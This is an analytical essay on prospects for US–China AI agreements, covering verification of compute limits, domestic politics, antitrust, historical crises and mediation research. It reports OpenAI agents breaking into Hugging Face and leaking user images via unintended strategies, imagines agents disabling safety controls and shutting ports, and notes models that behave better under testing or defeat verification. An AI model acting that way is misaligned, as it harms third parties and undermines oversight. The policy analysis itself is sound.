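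Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which each could count through espionage, but not armies or air forces. In the Cold War, too, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. Coe and Vaynman note that warships are easier to limit through such agreements than cyber weapons of similar power.

Large data centres are hard to hide, much as warships are, because they are big and use a great deal of electricity. It is harder to let an inspector check what the chips inside are doing, because the same building may hold the parameters of a company's best model, which a thief could copy, along with customers' data and perhaps military work. A complete list of data centres would also identify targets for the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe.

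Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a state that controls its press and whose military owns the relevant sites, because inspections there can reveal more that outsiders don't already know. By that reasoning, Beijing would resist inspections more than Washington would. But American companies also guard their models closely, and Washington has spent years trying to keep advanced AI technology from China.

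### What inspectors could find, and what they would miss

Verifying limits on AI development involves three jobs: tracking new chips, finding hidden ones, and checking what the known ones are doing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and concluded that finding hidden chips is the job most likely to fail.

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and three firms make the high-speed memory the processors need. Inspectors at those companies could record each new chip and track it to a declared data centre. They would miss chips that left the factory before the agreement.

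Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but had located data centres holding only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest to an owner, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power). Cooling equipment is distinctive at that size, but for 1,000 chips it looks like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips would go undetected. Their estimate for unconcealed sites rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

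The importance of a hidden site depends on the limit. Four of the eight proposals cap the number of operations used to train a model, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. An H100 chip running at about 40% of its top speed performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ operations in about three days but would take almost eight years to reach 10²⁷. A site with 100,000 could reach 10²⁷ in under ten months. A higher limit is therefore much easier to verify, but it also permits much stronger models.

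The strictest limit, 10²⁴, comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the detailed draft treaty of November 2025. It would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Countries would accept continuous checks at declared sites through inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and mechanisms built into the chips. If inspectors could not tell what a chip was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Some of the built-in mechanisms would let an international council disable chips remotely. These measures could probably detect most forbidden work at declared sites, but it is hard to imagine either government letting foreigners disable its chips.

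Researchers are looking for less intrusive methods. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The device would record hashes, which are short codes computed from the data. Inspectors could not read the data from a hash, but they could later tell whether anyone had altered the data. A separate set of computers would then have to repeat the work and judge whether it was legal, steps the proposal does not cover.

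*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tries to check a chip's work from the electric current it draws, using measurements from an Nvidia H200. This could help inspectors catch an owner who claims that a chip is answering customers' questions when it is training a model. Even if the method works on one instrumented chip, inspectors would need it to work on thousands in a rival's data centre, whose owner might be trying to deceive them.

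A ban on research would be harder still to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of these methods took fewer than eight H100s to develop, too few for any known technique to detect reliably. Whistleblowers, interviews and legal inspections could reveal some secret projects, partly because perhaps only tens of thousands of people can do this research. Researchers also have to test many promising ideas on a large scale, which is easier to detect.

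Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut such research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The figure could change a lot if AI systems take over the research, since they are easy to copy and do not blow the whistle unless designed to. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that a highly capable AI could not defeat.

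The five levels of agreement need very different amounts of all this:

| Level | What each side must be able to check | Useful methods | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dialogue | That officials attend | None needed | Whether the officials are serious |
| 2. Incident notification | That the other side reports serious incidents | Ordinary intelligence, journalists, whistleblowers | Incidents that a company or army keeps secret |
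| 3. Common testing | That developers run the agreed tests on the real model | Outside testers, records that identify the model | Undeclared models, and models that behave better in tests |
| 4. Limits on uses or capabilities | What declared models and chips are doing | Inspectors, network and power measurements, repeated runs | Hidden sites, and copies already in circulation |
| 5. Limits on development | Where nearly all advanced chips are, and what researchers are doing | Chip tracking, satellites, on-chip mechanisms, interviews | Small or well-hidden sites, and small experiments |

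Governments could start on level 3 with methods that exist today, especially if each tested its own models and let the other examine the procedure. Level 5 would rely on methods that researchers have not finished and on access that neither government has offered. Doubt about compliance is therefore a good reason to refuse a training cap in 2026, but not to refuse common tests.

### Who can speak for the United States?

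Even perfect inspections would only show whether a country was complying. Its negotiators must also be able to secure that compliance. Zartman uses the term "valid spokesman" for a negotiator who represents a side and can deliver its compliance. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has done much of the American talking on AI so far, but private companies build the models.

The US government has shown that it can stop a company from releasing a model. In June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to the personal newsletter *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Another newsletter, *AI #173*, lists a White House pause on deployment. But stopping a release is much simpler than supervising everything a company trains in its own data centres.

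Relations between the government and the companies have also been poor. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use" of Anthropic's systems, and Anthropic refused. The administration cancelled Anthropic's contracts and labelled the company a national security risk, as Fortune (2026) reported in March, while OpenAI quickly made its own deal with the Pentagon. The dispute was over military use, but it suggests that a president could not assume the companies would cooperate with an international agreement.

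More than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July statement asking Washington to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the industry might have to control its pace to give society time to adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

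Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that companies had to slow down so that work on the risks could keep up. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. In June, Amodei had already called for binding rules that would require developers to put their models through technical testing, and had compared these rules to the Federal Aviation Administration's work on aircraft.

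These statements make it easier to believe that American companies would comply with a limit, but they are weaker evidence that the companies would sacrifice much for one. Anthropic first raised the idea of a conditional slowdown days after filing to go public, and critics have long accused it of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous (Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026)). Almost all the offers also depend on what competitors do. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, but no laboratory paused.

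Meanwhile, Trump, the one person who could commit the United States, didn't want to. He rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American vehicle-licensing offices known for long queues. Amodei replied that whether regulation helps or harms depends on its content, according to Fortune (2026).

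A later president might be more willing to make a deal but would still have to make it last. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and the Senate never approved SALT II. A president can make an agreement without the Senate, but the next one can abandon it, as Trump did in 2018 with the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. China would have to wonder whether the United States would keep the deal after the next election, a concern that matters more for a five-year pause than for a hotline.

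### Could the companies agree among themselves?

American companies might try to make a slowdown credible before their government did, but competition law is an obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually hold agreements between competitors to limit output illegal without asking whether the competitors had good reasons. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a coordinated pause this way.

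The terms that would make a pause believable also make it legally risky. A firm that promises to stop, reports its test results to competitors, lets them verify its compliance and accepts a penalty for cheating creates strong evidence of an agreement under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. A company that slows down on its own faces little risk under Section 1 but has no assurance that its rivals will follow.

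A court might not accept safety as a defence to an antitrust claim. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic if a catastrophe threatened people outside the transaction, but a company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation and triple damages. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division also warned AI companies in April about sharing information and collaborating (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)).

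Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they claimed that the public exchange between the companies' leaders on 12 September was part of an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, and Altman had answered that companies need not wait for one.

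The complaint also cites the July statement as a sign of earlier coordination. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or slowing down separately. The plaintiffs may struggle to prove their case, because four executives saying in public that AI should slow down is not clearly an agreement to slow it. The suit can still discourage the companies from making their plans more specific.

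None of this would much harm an agreement between governments. If Congress required developers to stop at a certain level of capability, a company that obeyed would be following the law rather than conspiring with competitors. Felstead thinks such a statute would largely remove the antitrust problem, though he sees no sign of one. Without one, the companies cannot easily give China the detailed, verifiable commitment that Washington has declined to make.

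### Who can speak for China?

The Chinese government has more direct power over its companies than the American government has over its own. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale days before trading was due to begin. Since August 2023, national rules have applied to companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public, and many services must undergo security assessments and register. Xi Jinping can also serve unlimited terms as president, so his promises might last longer than an American president's.

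Beijing's power over companies doesn't guarantee that it supervises them closely, though. The 2023 rules do not cover models that a developer builds but does not offer to the public, and a training cap would have to cover those. Beijing also cannot recall open models that people around the world have already downloaded, so it could promise only to restrict future releases.

It is also unclear which part of the Chinese government is responsible, since diplomats led the talks in 2024 and trade negotiators led them in 2026. A channel for incidents can still work if somebody responds when it is used, but an agreement on inspections would need a negotiator with authority over the companies, data centres and probably the armed forces.

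American officials are likely to doubt Beijing's willingness to make its laboratories comply more than its ability to do so. China has no free press and its courts answer to the Communist Party, so a secret state project would be less likely to come to light there than in the United States. Whistleblower schemes would therefore reassure the United States about China less than they would reassure China about the United States.

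Chinese observers also have doubts. An analysis from Fudan University noted that Anthropic's conditional pause would need both American and Chinese laboratories to join, and discussed the company's safety message under the heading "long-term positioning". One university's analysis is not enough to establish what the government thinks. But if officials in Beijing share this view, they may see the American companies' calls for restraint as a business strategy or a way to preserve a lead, and the calls would do little to convince them that there is a way out.

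### Who could wreck a deal?

Stedman's point about divisions within each party also applies to AI. Some groups could stop a government from signing an agreement, and others could break one that it had signed.

Chip companies have a reason to oppose a cap because they sell the hardware used in the AI race. According to Parekh, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, publicly disagreed with the idea of a slowdown two days before Amodei's essay. Investors in AI companies could object too, since Bloomberg put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June, a price that presumably assumes a lot of growth. Neither group could easily cheat on a well-monitored cap, but both could lobby against one.

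Armed forces are in a stronger position because they can argue against admitting inspectors to sites where they have secrets. If their government signs anyway, they may be able to run a hidden project with state money and professional security. Scher lists such projects among the three main threats to a research ban, along with established AI companies and independent researchers who believe that the ban is wrong. An independent group would probably make slow progress, but it might discover a new method and publish it for everyone to use.

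Negotiators could try to win some of these groups over. For example, they could exempt ordinary commercial services from a cap, as the draft treaty's supporters suggest, so that companies could keep selling their existing models. They could also keep inspectors out of military sites, but the most dangerous cheating might happen there.

The damage any of these groups could do depends on the level of the agreement. One well-hidden project could defeat a cap on training even if every other laboratory complied, but it could do little damage to an incident channel, which remains useful as long as the two governments report most of what goes wrong.

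## When a crisis opens negotiations and when it closes them

A frightening incident could raise both governments' estimates of the danger within days. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, quoted in *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026), says real momentum has historically come only after a tragic accident. He cites the global standards that followed the Bhopal chemical disaster of 1984 and the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. But sudden events have also wrecked talks that were making progress.

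### Focal crises, focal points and slow pressure

A focal crisis is a sudden harmful or alarming event that draws the parties' attention to the same danger at the same time. The term is easy to confuse with "focal point", which the economist Thomas Schelling used in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) for a solution that each side picks because it expects the other to pick it. Schelling asked people where they would go to meet somebody in New York if they couldn't arrange a place beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station because they expected the other person to think of it too.

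A focal crisis gives governments a reason to agree, while a focal point helps them settle on terms. The rule that humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons works well as a focal point because it has no obvious halfway position. A cap on training has no obvious level at which to set it. The strictest and loosest existing proposals differ by a factor of a thousand, so even two frightened governments would still have to negotiate the number.

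Slow pressure, such as rising costs or a shrinking lead, doesn't require a leader to respond on any particular day, and each government can explain it differently. A crisis happens on a specific date, and reporters ask both leaders about it that evening. Zartman's catastrophe, which he describes as a precipice beside a plateau, counts as a focal crisis if both parties see it.

### From an event to an agreement

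A crisis can lead to an agreement through five steps.

1. Something happens that both governments notice and take seriously.
2. They reach a similar diagnosis of what went wrong.
3. Each concludes that carrying on as before is more dangerous than it had thought.
4. Somebody already has a remedy on paper, so officials can start from a text while the leaders are still paying attention.
5. The leaders can accept the remedy without looking weak, and can get it through their own political systems.

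This resembles the political scientist John Kingdon's account of how issues reach the top of a government's agenda, in which a problem, a ready-made policy and favourable politics have to coincide.

A chain of this length fails easily. To use invented numbers, if the event has happened and each of the other four steps has a 70% chance of following the one before, the chain succeeds only about 24% of the time. If diplomats prepare well enough to make steps 4 and 5 each 95% likely, it succeeds about 44% of the time. Preparation is the part that governments can work on before anything goes wrong.

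Step 2 also matters because it can affect how much a government trusts its rival. In the earlier numerical example, a higher estimate of the risk of catastrophe could make a confident government prefer a deal, but fear of cheating could cancel that effect. A government that regards an accident as a shared problem may therefore take the deal, while an equally frightened government that blames its rival may trust the rival less and keep racing.

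### Cuba and the agreements of 1963

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

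During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev moved slowly. The Americans needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters, and the Soviets broadcast his final acceptance over the radio to save time. The hotline agreement of June 1963 addressed this problem. The United States had already proposed faster communication between heads of government in April 1962, six months before the crisis.

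The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, on 5 August 1963. They had been negotiating about tests since October 1958. Less than two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans and British had offered a draft ban covering the same three environments, and the Soviet Union had turned it down. In July 1963 it accepted a very similar ban.

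The crisis probably helped to change Khrushchev's mind, but the treaty came nine months later, and other factors may also have contributed. Both countries had just finished large series of tests, the public was worried about radioactive fallout, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, which opposed the treaty.

The Cuban missile crisis did not settle the dispute over inspections. Khrushchev offered two or three visits a year to check suspicious tremors, and the Americans wanted at least seven. The 1963 test ban treaty therefore left out underground tests, which were hard to detect from abroad, and both countries continued them for decades. Fear of nuclear war had brought agreement only on the tests that could be monitored without inspectors. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone who expects an AI accident to produce a verified cap on training.

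### Chernobyl and the two conventions

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation.

Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions in Vienna. One requires a country to notify others of an accident if dangerous radiation may cross a border. The other sets out how countries can ask for and give help. Government experts had drafted both in about four weeks that summer.

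They could work so fast because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on notification in 1985. It had begun that work after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which did far less damage and led to no treaty of its own.

After Chernobyl, countries took until 1994 to agree on a binding convention on the safety of nuclear plants, and it relies on them reviewing one another's reports instead of on penalties. On the five levels of AI agreement, the equivalent of level 2 took five months and something closer to level 3 took eight years.

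### The U-2 and the Taiwan visit

On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane deep inside its territory. The leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France were due to meet in Paris two weeks later. The US government first said the plane was a weather aircraft that had strayed off course. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then revealed that his forces had captured the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, alive, and President Dwight Eisenhower accepted responsibility for the flight.

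In Paris on 16 May, Khrushchev demanded that Eisenhower condemn the flights and punish those responsible. Eisenhower said that the flights had stopped but refused to apologise. The summit collapsed before the leaders reached the agenda.

That agenda included a test ban. By the end of March both sides had accepted the outline of a treaty that would ban all tests except the smallest underground ones, which would be halted temporarily. They still disagreed about inspections and the length of the halt. Nobody knows whether the leaders would have settled these points. Khrushchev may already have doubted that he would get what he wanted on Berlin, in which case the plane gave him a good reason to leave. The plane also made inspections harder to defend in Moscow, where officials had long called them a cover for spying.

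The other failure had even less to do with the subject of the talks. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. China regards the island as its own territory, and on 5 August it announced eight countermeasures. One of them suspended its climate talks with the United States, although the two countries had agreed to set up a working group at the Glasgow climate conference in November 2021. The talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022, so the visit delayed them by about three months. According to *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma*, American diplomats still cite the episode as an example of China manipulating dialogue for political gain.

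While it was holding large military exercises around Taiwan, China also cancelled meetings at which the two armed forces discussed how to avoid accidents at sea. An AI incident channel could fail in the same way, because an angry government can stop answering. The two countries agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, as the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported, but a memorandum can't force either government to answer.

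### What separated the successes from the failures

| | Cuba, 1962 | Chernobyl, 1986 | U-2, 1960 | Taiwan visit, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger that both sides recognised | A nuclear war that neither wanted | Radiation crossing borders without warning | None | None connected with the climate |
| Groundwork | Four years of test-ban talks, a draft treaty and a hotline proposal | Two sets of guidelines | Eighteen months of test-ban talks | A planned working group |
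| Effect of refusing to talk | The danger would remain | The danger would remain | It punished Washington | It punished Washington |
| What followed | Hotline and partial test ban | Two conventions | No summit and no test ban | About three months without climate talks |

Because of earlier groundwork, governments could move quickly after Cuba and Chernobyl, and the agreements they reached looked much like the drafts that already existed. But all four cases had some groundwork, so it does not explain why some crises opened negotiations and others closed them.

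The crises differ most clearly in what a government could gain by refusing to talk. After Cuba and Chernobyl, a refusal would have left it exposed to the same danger. In 1960 and 2022, walking out was a convenient way to punish the other side, and the government that walked out felt no less safe. Blame doesn't explain the difference, since Washington blamed Moscow for putting missiles in Cuba and nobody doubted whose reactor had exploded at Chernobyl.

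The leaders' room for manoeuvre mattered too. Kennedy's promise to remove the missiles from Turkey stayed secret, so he did not have to defend it at home. In a television address in May 1986, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev himself called for an international warning system, which helped turn the embarrassment of Chernobyl into a proposal. Khrushchev, by contrast, demanded a public apology for the U-2 flights, a humiliation that Eisenhower could hardly accept.

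Four well-known cases can't establish a rule, and hindsight makes it easier to see what mattered. But the cases suggest questions to ask about the AI events of 2026.

### Mythos in the spring of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic said it had built a model, Mythos, that was too good at finding holes in cyberdefences to release publicly. The announcement was alarming, but it concerned a demonstrated ability rather than an accident, so governments had no damage to blame on anyone, though they could still disagree about whom to fear.

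Chinese state media were sceptical at first but later wrote of Mythos's unprecedented ability to attack computer systems. China had no early access to the model, and on 13 May Chen reported for Reuters on concerns that somebody could use it to break into Chinese software and financial systems. Some Chinese commentators also suspected that American laboratories were using talk of safety to keep control of the technology.

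There is direct evidence that Mythos affected the diplomacy. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the US and Chinese governments quietly explored reviving talks on an emergency channel. Officials attributed this to alarm about Mythos in both capitals, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, said in the same report that the incoming Trump team had been uninterested when he urged it to continue the Geneva dialogue, but that its attitude had changed within a few weeks.

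MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reported after the Beijing summit that the governments had agreed to resume their dialogue, though the first published texts to list it date from September. Chip controls were not discussed at the summit, which removed one of the obstacles of 2024. But the meeting was mostly about trade, according to a report summarised in Maxwell School's *Yingyi Ma Cited in TIME Article on the Trump-Xi Summit and AI* (2026).

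The momentum then weakened. American officials wanted at least one round of talks devoted to AI before Xi's visit in September, and their priority was a joint working group of technical experts with the authority to negotiate. After many delays, the two governments had to combine AI and trade in one meeting, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). Four months after the summit, they had not held a meeting devoted to AI, whereas the countries that responded to Chernobyl had completed two conventions five months after the accident.

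Mythos may also have pushed the governments apart. It made AI look more dangerous, but it made a lead in AI look more valuable too. "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over," Bessent told the Wall Street Journal in April. China Books Review's *Before parity* predicted that Washington would want stricter chip controls to delay a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, and that Beijing would see them as a breach of the truce. Washington tightened the controls in November, but by then a different event had changed the politics of chips.

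### OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

Later in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, updated from July to September, calls this the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found in its models. An unreleased, highly capable research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI first treated the break-in as a security problem, but later concluded that the models, in trying to solve hard tasks, had resorted to strategies their developers did not intend.

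Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, reported in August that unauthorised message boards were central to the breach and that the company had called it a "warning shot" to the world. In September, Fortune reported that the agents had also leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

This incident had some useful features as a potential focal crisis. OpenAI blamed its own models, so no government had to accuse another. The company also published an explanation of the cause, and the damage was limited. But because the laboratory was American, Chinese officials could regard the incident as an American failure. They would see a danger to China only if they believed that Chinese AI agents might do the same.

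The American agenda in September fits the incident well. Washington wanted the two countries to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and suggested asking laboratories to "police themselves", according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). It also planned to raise the misuse of AI agents, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). On 20 September Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

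The break-in probably does not deserve most of the credit, because officials were already exploring an emergency channel in May, when Mythos was the new worry and OpenAI had not yet published its findings. The break-in may have influenced which incidents the Americans wanted to cover and kept the proposal under discussion over the summer. There is no comparable evidence about the Chinese side.

Sam Altman told Fortune that month that a deal between Trump and Xi would be "like a one-page document". That length is about right for a promise to share warnings, if officials work out the details elsewhere. But one page is too short to set out how inspectors would check what an unreleased research model was doing inside a laboratory, where this incident began.

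### The PHP flaws of October

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that had existed for years. Website operators around the world, including government agencies and media organisations, took their services offline as a precaution. AI helped researchers turn the flaws into working attacks and helped defenders test the repairs, according to *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026).

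This danger was more widely shared than the break-in at Hugging Face because any country with websites was exposed. But different attackers were soon blamed. Arghire (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls*, reported on 28 October that Chinese hackers had used the flaws against an organisation affiliated with the US government. Others suspected North Korea of scanning the internet for vulnerable machines. A European government body lost password data in an attack that showed signs of AI agents being used (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity*, 2026). By 30 October the American cybersecurity agency had confirmed that attackers were using the flaws (International Business Times, *Hackers are exploiting PHP2Shell flaws before organizations can patch*, 2026).

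People could even disagree about what the problem was. Those worried about AI could say that models had made old software flaws newly dangerous, while others could say that the software had always been defective and AI had finally helped people fix it. Both would be partly right, so the episode doesn't point clearly to any rule about AI.

On 23 October, two days after the fixes, The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported that the two governments were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the Shenzhen summit. There appears to be no evidence that the PHP flaws influenced the negotiators. In September, the governments had already promised a November exchange on AI, so they would have been preparing for it anyway.

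### A scandal that did not stop the talks

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 helped open arms control negotiations. Within a year, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to set up a hotline and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Other crises have halted diplomacy. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May 1960, and the Paris summit collapsed later that month after Eisenhower refused to apologize for the flights. In February 2023, the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, postponed a trip to Beijing after a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States. He went in June, and the two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

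The Huang scandal looked a little like the U-2 affair, since both involved an accusation of spying just before a summit. A Bloomberg columnist wrote that the scandal had ended the already faint hopes for AI cooperation. But MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, predicted that Washington would tighten its chip controls while the AI dialogue went ahead.

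MacCarthy was right about the chip controls, but Trump and Xi still discussed AI at the summit. Bessent said afterwards that the spying allegations had not come up in their meeting, according to AsiaOne. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gave no terms for the agreement.

Neither president had much to gain by walking out, since both wanted to preserve the trade truce. In 2022, Beijing wanted to show how strongly it objected, and stopping the climate talks was one way to do so. A provocation seems to close negotiations mainly when at least one leader would rather use it than get past it. It also helped that the AI talks required so little of either government. A spying scandal might have done more harm to a negotiation over inspections, where the fear of spying is already one of the main obstacles.

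### What kind of AI event would help?

A crisis is most likely to help negotiations if it could plainly have happened to either country, and if investigators can trace it to a particular system and operator. It also helps if engineers in both countries can agree on how the system failed, and if the crisis is serious enough to frighten leaders but leaves them and their institutions able to negotiate.

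Suppose AI agents from an American developer and a Chinese one shut down the ports of Los Angeles and Shanghai in the same month. Both developers publish their logs, and engineers find that the agents had disabled the safety controls because the controls slowed their work. Nobody intended the damage, and each government can see that its own companies might cause similar damage again. Officials could respond by setting up a channel for communicating about incidents, with agreed definitions, and perhaps a common test for agents before they control ports. They would still have no way to verify a cap on training.

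Suppose that a cyberattack during a confrontation over Taiwan cuts off electricity to an American city, and investigators trace it to a Chinese open model. They would know who built the model but not who used it. The attacker might be the Chinese armed forces, a criminal group or a third country hoping to provoke a conflict. American politicians would demand retaliation before investigators had an answer. Talks with Beijing that week would look like weakness, even if the attack had come from somewhere else.

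Attribution can therefore help or hurt negotiations. Tracing a failure to a cause that both countries share gives them a problem to fix, but tracing an attack to the rival's government may make the victim want to punish it. An event could also deepen the rivalry if it looked like a victory for one side. If one country's secret model suddenly made the other's military computers useless, both governments would pay attention, but the first country would have less reason to stop and the second would feel it had to catch up.

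### Is it reckless to count on a warning?

Waiting for a disaster to prompt an agreement is morally troubling because people may be hurt or killed. It may also fail to produce one. The first serious AI accident could be too large to recover from, or it could set governments against each other. Officials might conclude from a series of smaller incidents that AI accidents are always manageable. People who expect a disaster to bring about the agreement they want may also be tempted to exaggerate every incident, which would make the next warning less believable.

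Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each year there is a 10% chance of a survivable warning and a 3% chance of a catastrophe. The warning then comes first about 77% of the time. Without preparation, a warning leads to an agreement 24% of the time, so the overall chance that the first warning brings an agreement before a catastrophe is about 18%. Preparation raises that chance to about 34%, so even a well-prepared government that relied only on the first warning would fail about two times in three.

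Officials can prepare for a crisis without waiting for one. They can draft a definition of a serious incident, agree on who would investigate, and decide what they would propose in the first week. This work requires few resources, and they could use the results at an ordinary summit if no crisis came. Governments have signed some treaties before the disaster they feared happened, so agreement doesn't require an accident.

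Preparing a draft agreement in advance is a good answer to the charge of recklessness, as long as a government with a draft ready doesn't feel that it has dealt with the problem and put off the harder work on verification. Three Mile Island suggests a better use for small warnings. That accident brought no treaty, but it led to the guidelines that experts turned into two conventions after Chernobyl. American and Chinese officials could use the Hugging Face break-in the same way, by working out together whether it would have counted as a reportable incident, who should have sent the alert and what it should have contained.

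## What studies of mediated crises have found

Even well-prepared governments may fail to reach any agreement on their own after a crisis, and a third party might help. Zartman holds that a mediator can turn a ripe moment into talks. Political scientists have checked such claims against hundreds of international crises since 1918 and tested some of them in experiments with students. Mediators seem to help rivals reach agreements, but researchers disagree about why and about whether the agreements last.

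### How researchers count crises and successes

Most of these studies use data from the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project, which Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld led for decades. Version 16 of the dataset covers 512 crises from 1918 to 2021, but the best-known studies of mediation used an earlier release, which covers 434 crises and ends in 2001.

Brecher and Wilkenfeld's codebook, *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2001* (2003), defines a crisis partly by what leaders perceive. A state is in a crisis when its top leaders see a threat to basic values, think they have limited time to respond, and consider military hostilities likely. A crisis can occur without any fighting. For example, one began in March 1935, when Germany closed its border with Lithuania and imposed economic sanctions in response to trials of Nazis there.

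Because perceptions matter, one side can be in a crisis when the other is not. Hewitt and Wilkenfeld found 109 such one-sided crises between 1918 and 1994.

The American–Chinese AI race is not a crisis by this definition, since neither government seems to expect fighting over it soon. The break-in at Hugging Face would not qualify either. A new model conceivably could, because the codebook lists a change in a weapon or offensive capability as a possible trigger, but only if leaders feared it would lead to hostilities.

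The 2003 release recorded only whether mediation took place. The project later added a set of variables on what mediators did, according to the International Crisis Behavior Project's *Project Info*. Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues (2006), in *Mediation style and crisis outcomes*, used the new information to measure success in three ways:

- the crisis ended in a formal agreement, such as a treaty or a ceasefire;
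- the mediator helped to bring the crisis to an end;
- tension fell afterwards, which in these data means that the same adversaries had no new crisis for five years.

These standards are fairly generous. A ceasefire counts as a formal agreement even if it collapses after a month, and two countries count as having reduced their tension if they stay quiet for five years, even if they spend those years preparing for the next war.

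Mediators took part in 128 of the 434 crises, or about 30%. The share was 46% for 1990–2001, according to figures in Hörner, Morelli and Squintani's *Mediation and Peace* (2015). Beardsley, Quinn and Wilkenfeld's *Mediating complex crises* (2019) reports that mediation has become less common since then.

### Facilitation, formulation and manipulation

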